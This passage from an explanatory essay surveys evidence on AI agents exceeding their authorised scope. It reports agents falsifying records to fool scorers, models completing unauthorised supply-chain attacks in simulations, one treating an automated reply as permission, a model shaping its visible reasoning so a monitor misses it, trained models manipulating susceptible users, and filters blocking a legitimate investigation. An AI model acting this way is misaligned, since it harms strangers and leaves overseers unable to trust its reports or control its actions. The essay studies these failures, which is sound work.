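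About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained false records of what an agent had done. When the agents explained why they wanted to falsify records, they always meant to deceive the scoring program rather than a person. But the records would also have misled anyone who relied on them. The disease agent would do much the same if it got its operators to record cures that never happened.

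Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to read all the transcripts, and relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They studied only agents that had used the shared messages, so their figures don't show what fraction of all the agents OpenAI started went out of scope. They also didn't investigate how training had produced this behaviour, because that was outside the terms they had agreed with OpenAI.

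### Whether newer models do better

In September 2026, AISI published a test of whether a newer model would repeat the attack on the open-source project. The test ran entirely in simulation, again with the filters off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

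AISI then rewrote the instructions to specify that only the listed, local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

OpenAI's own test gave the opposite result. After the Hugging Face incident, the company built an evaluation to see whether models would exceed their scope when a task was difficult or impossible. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* puts the rate at which they did so at 48.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that OpenAI gives its released models, and 0.0% for Astra. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI's launch announcement for giving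 this comparison but omitting outside testers' less favourable findings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does describe such findings, and OpenAI later changed it to warn that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In the company's internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* connects the decision with a concern that existing safeguards may not be enough for future models. OpenAI has not published how often the model exceeded its scope, so nobody outside the company can compare it with its predecessors.

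Anthropic also compared older and newer models in a simulation of the incident in which Mythos 5 published the malicious package. The table shows the results alongside the others.

| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's count of cheating | GPT-5.4: 14.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 12.6% |
| AISI's simulated attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol: 6.3% | GPT-6 Astra: 29.2% |
| OpenAI's difficult or impossible tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol: 48.2% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.0% |
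| Anthropic's simulated incident | Mythos 5: about 80% | Mythos 5.1: about 30% |

These results don't show whether more capable models cross limits more or less often. AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability, and suggested that how developers train a model matters a great deal. Motivated reasoning may increase with capability, since AISI saw more of it in Mythos 5 than in less capable Claude models. But Anthropic found that biased reasoning had generally become less common in its released models over time.

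Each comparison also has its own weakness. Anthropic chose its scenario because Mythos 5 had behaved badly in it, so almost any other model was likely to look better. Developers may have trained their newer models to avoid the failures these tests measure. A model that detects it is in a simulation may behave differently outside it, which AISI considers the main limitation of its Astra results.

The number of attacks a model completes depends on its skill as well as how often it tries to break the rules. Suppose two models each attempt an attack in 40% of runs. If one succeeds in 15% of its attempts and the other in 75%, they complete attacks in 6% and 30% of runs. A difference in skill may explain part of the gap in AISI's figures, but it can't explain all of it, because Astra also engaged in unauthorised activity at a higher rate.

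A more capable agent can do more damage when it crosses a limit, even if it crosses limits no more often. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) summarises results that AISI published in December 2026 from its hardest practice network. GPT-6 Astra and the later GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The test measured what the models could do, not whether they would leave other systems alone.

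### What failed

This evidence doesn't refute the designs in the earlier sections, because the published accounts don't suggest anyone had used them. The agents had goals that deception could serve, and their operators relied mainly on instructions and general training to restrain them. A path-specific objective or a MONA-style overseer would have changed what the agents gained from deception, but nobody has tested either on agents like these.

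The incidents show that limits meant to deny an agent the means to do harm can fail through human error. OpenAI meant to isolate its agents but overlooked a channel between them. A testing partner meant to keep Anthropic's models off the Internet but left the connection open. Yudkowsky advised designers to build an agent as if it would get Internet access at some unpredictable time. Anthropic's models got that access by accident, and several used it to attack strangers because this seemed to help with their task.

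Anthropic also checked whether its other safeguards would have prevented the incidents. Its new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour, and the filters on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it classified the targets as simulated based on that reasoning. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports a related problem with Astra, which has become better at controlling what appears in its written reasoning.

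### Influence on users

Breaking into computers is only indirect evidence of whether the disease agent would manipulate its operators, who talk to it every day and may come to trust it. More direct evidence comes from research on chatbots. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Marcus Williams and colleagues (2024) trained language models to win approval from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate users who rewarded them for it. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, they learned to recognise those users and behaved normally with everyone else.

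This makes the manipulation easy to miss. If 2% of users are susceptible, a developer who reads the model's conversations with 50 randomly chosen users has a 36% chance of seeing no susceptible users. The model would look honest on average. The disease agent might too, if it misled only the one operator who liked dramatic results.

A milder version of the problem soon appeared in a real product, ChatGPT. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said that a new training signal based on users' ratings had probably contributed. In April 2026, AISI announced a paper showing that this behaviour, which researchers call sycophancy, also depends on how users phrase their messages. Operators might therefore get franker reports if they ask an agent whether a drug works instead of telling it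 that they think it does.

AI systems have also become very good at changing people's minds when asked to. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested this on nearly 77,000 people. Training models to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that worked best also tended to make their claims less accurate. The June 2026 preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* reported that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

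These studies make it harder to argue that the operators would be safe because an agent would be bad at influencing them. If the disease agent would benefit from more laboratories, it could probably make a very convincing case for them, which might contain errors the operators didn't notice. However, persuading someone isn't the same as manipulating them, and an AI that can persuade people when asked may not try to do so while working on a drug.

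The proposal depends most on whether an agent will avoid manipulating its operators' judgement while it works hard on something else, and there is much less evidence about this. The cybersecurity tests set a limit, but they mostly involve computers and strangers rather than operators. The persuasion studies set no limit because they measure how much an AI can persuade ordinary people. A better test would give an agent a long scientific project in which it could gain more resources by misleading the people in charge. Researchers could then compare its reports with the true results.

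### What the restrictions cost

Some restrictions remove nearly all of a model's usefulness to the public. While OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra, its customers can't use it for anything, even work unrelated to computer security. Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026 only to selected organisations, so others couldn't use it to find weaknesses in their own software. Kumari reports that US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month.

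Restrictions also slow developers down. In August 2026, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. AISI now expects its staff to justify giving an agent Internet access, which used to be normal in its cybersecurity tests. Agents needed that access to download tools, so restricting it may make the tests less realistic.

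Filters can also block legitimate work. Axios reports that the guardrails of leading American models hindered Hugging Face when it tried to analyse the attack on its own systems. It used GLM 5.2 instead, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. An investigator's questions about an attack can closely resemble an attacker's, so a filter meant to stop attackers may also stop investigators. In this case the restriction delayed the analysis but didn't prevent it, and the American companies lost a user.

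These examples don't show how much usefulness the restrictions remove overall. To measure that, researchers would have to give the same model the same legitimate tasks with and without each restriction, and count both the completed tasks and the violations. AISI's December test provides only part of this comparison because AISI had switched off the safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and $168 to break into the practice network. Many companies would pay that much to have their own defences tested, but the test doesn't show how much of this work they could get from a model with its safeguards on.
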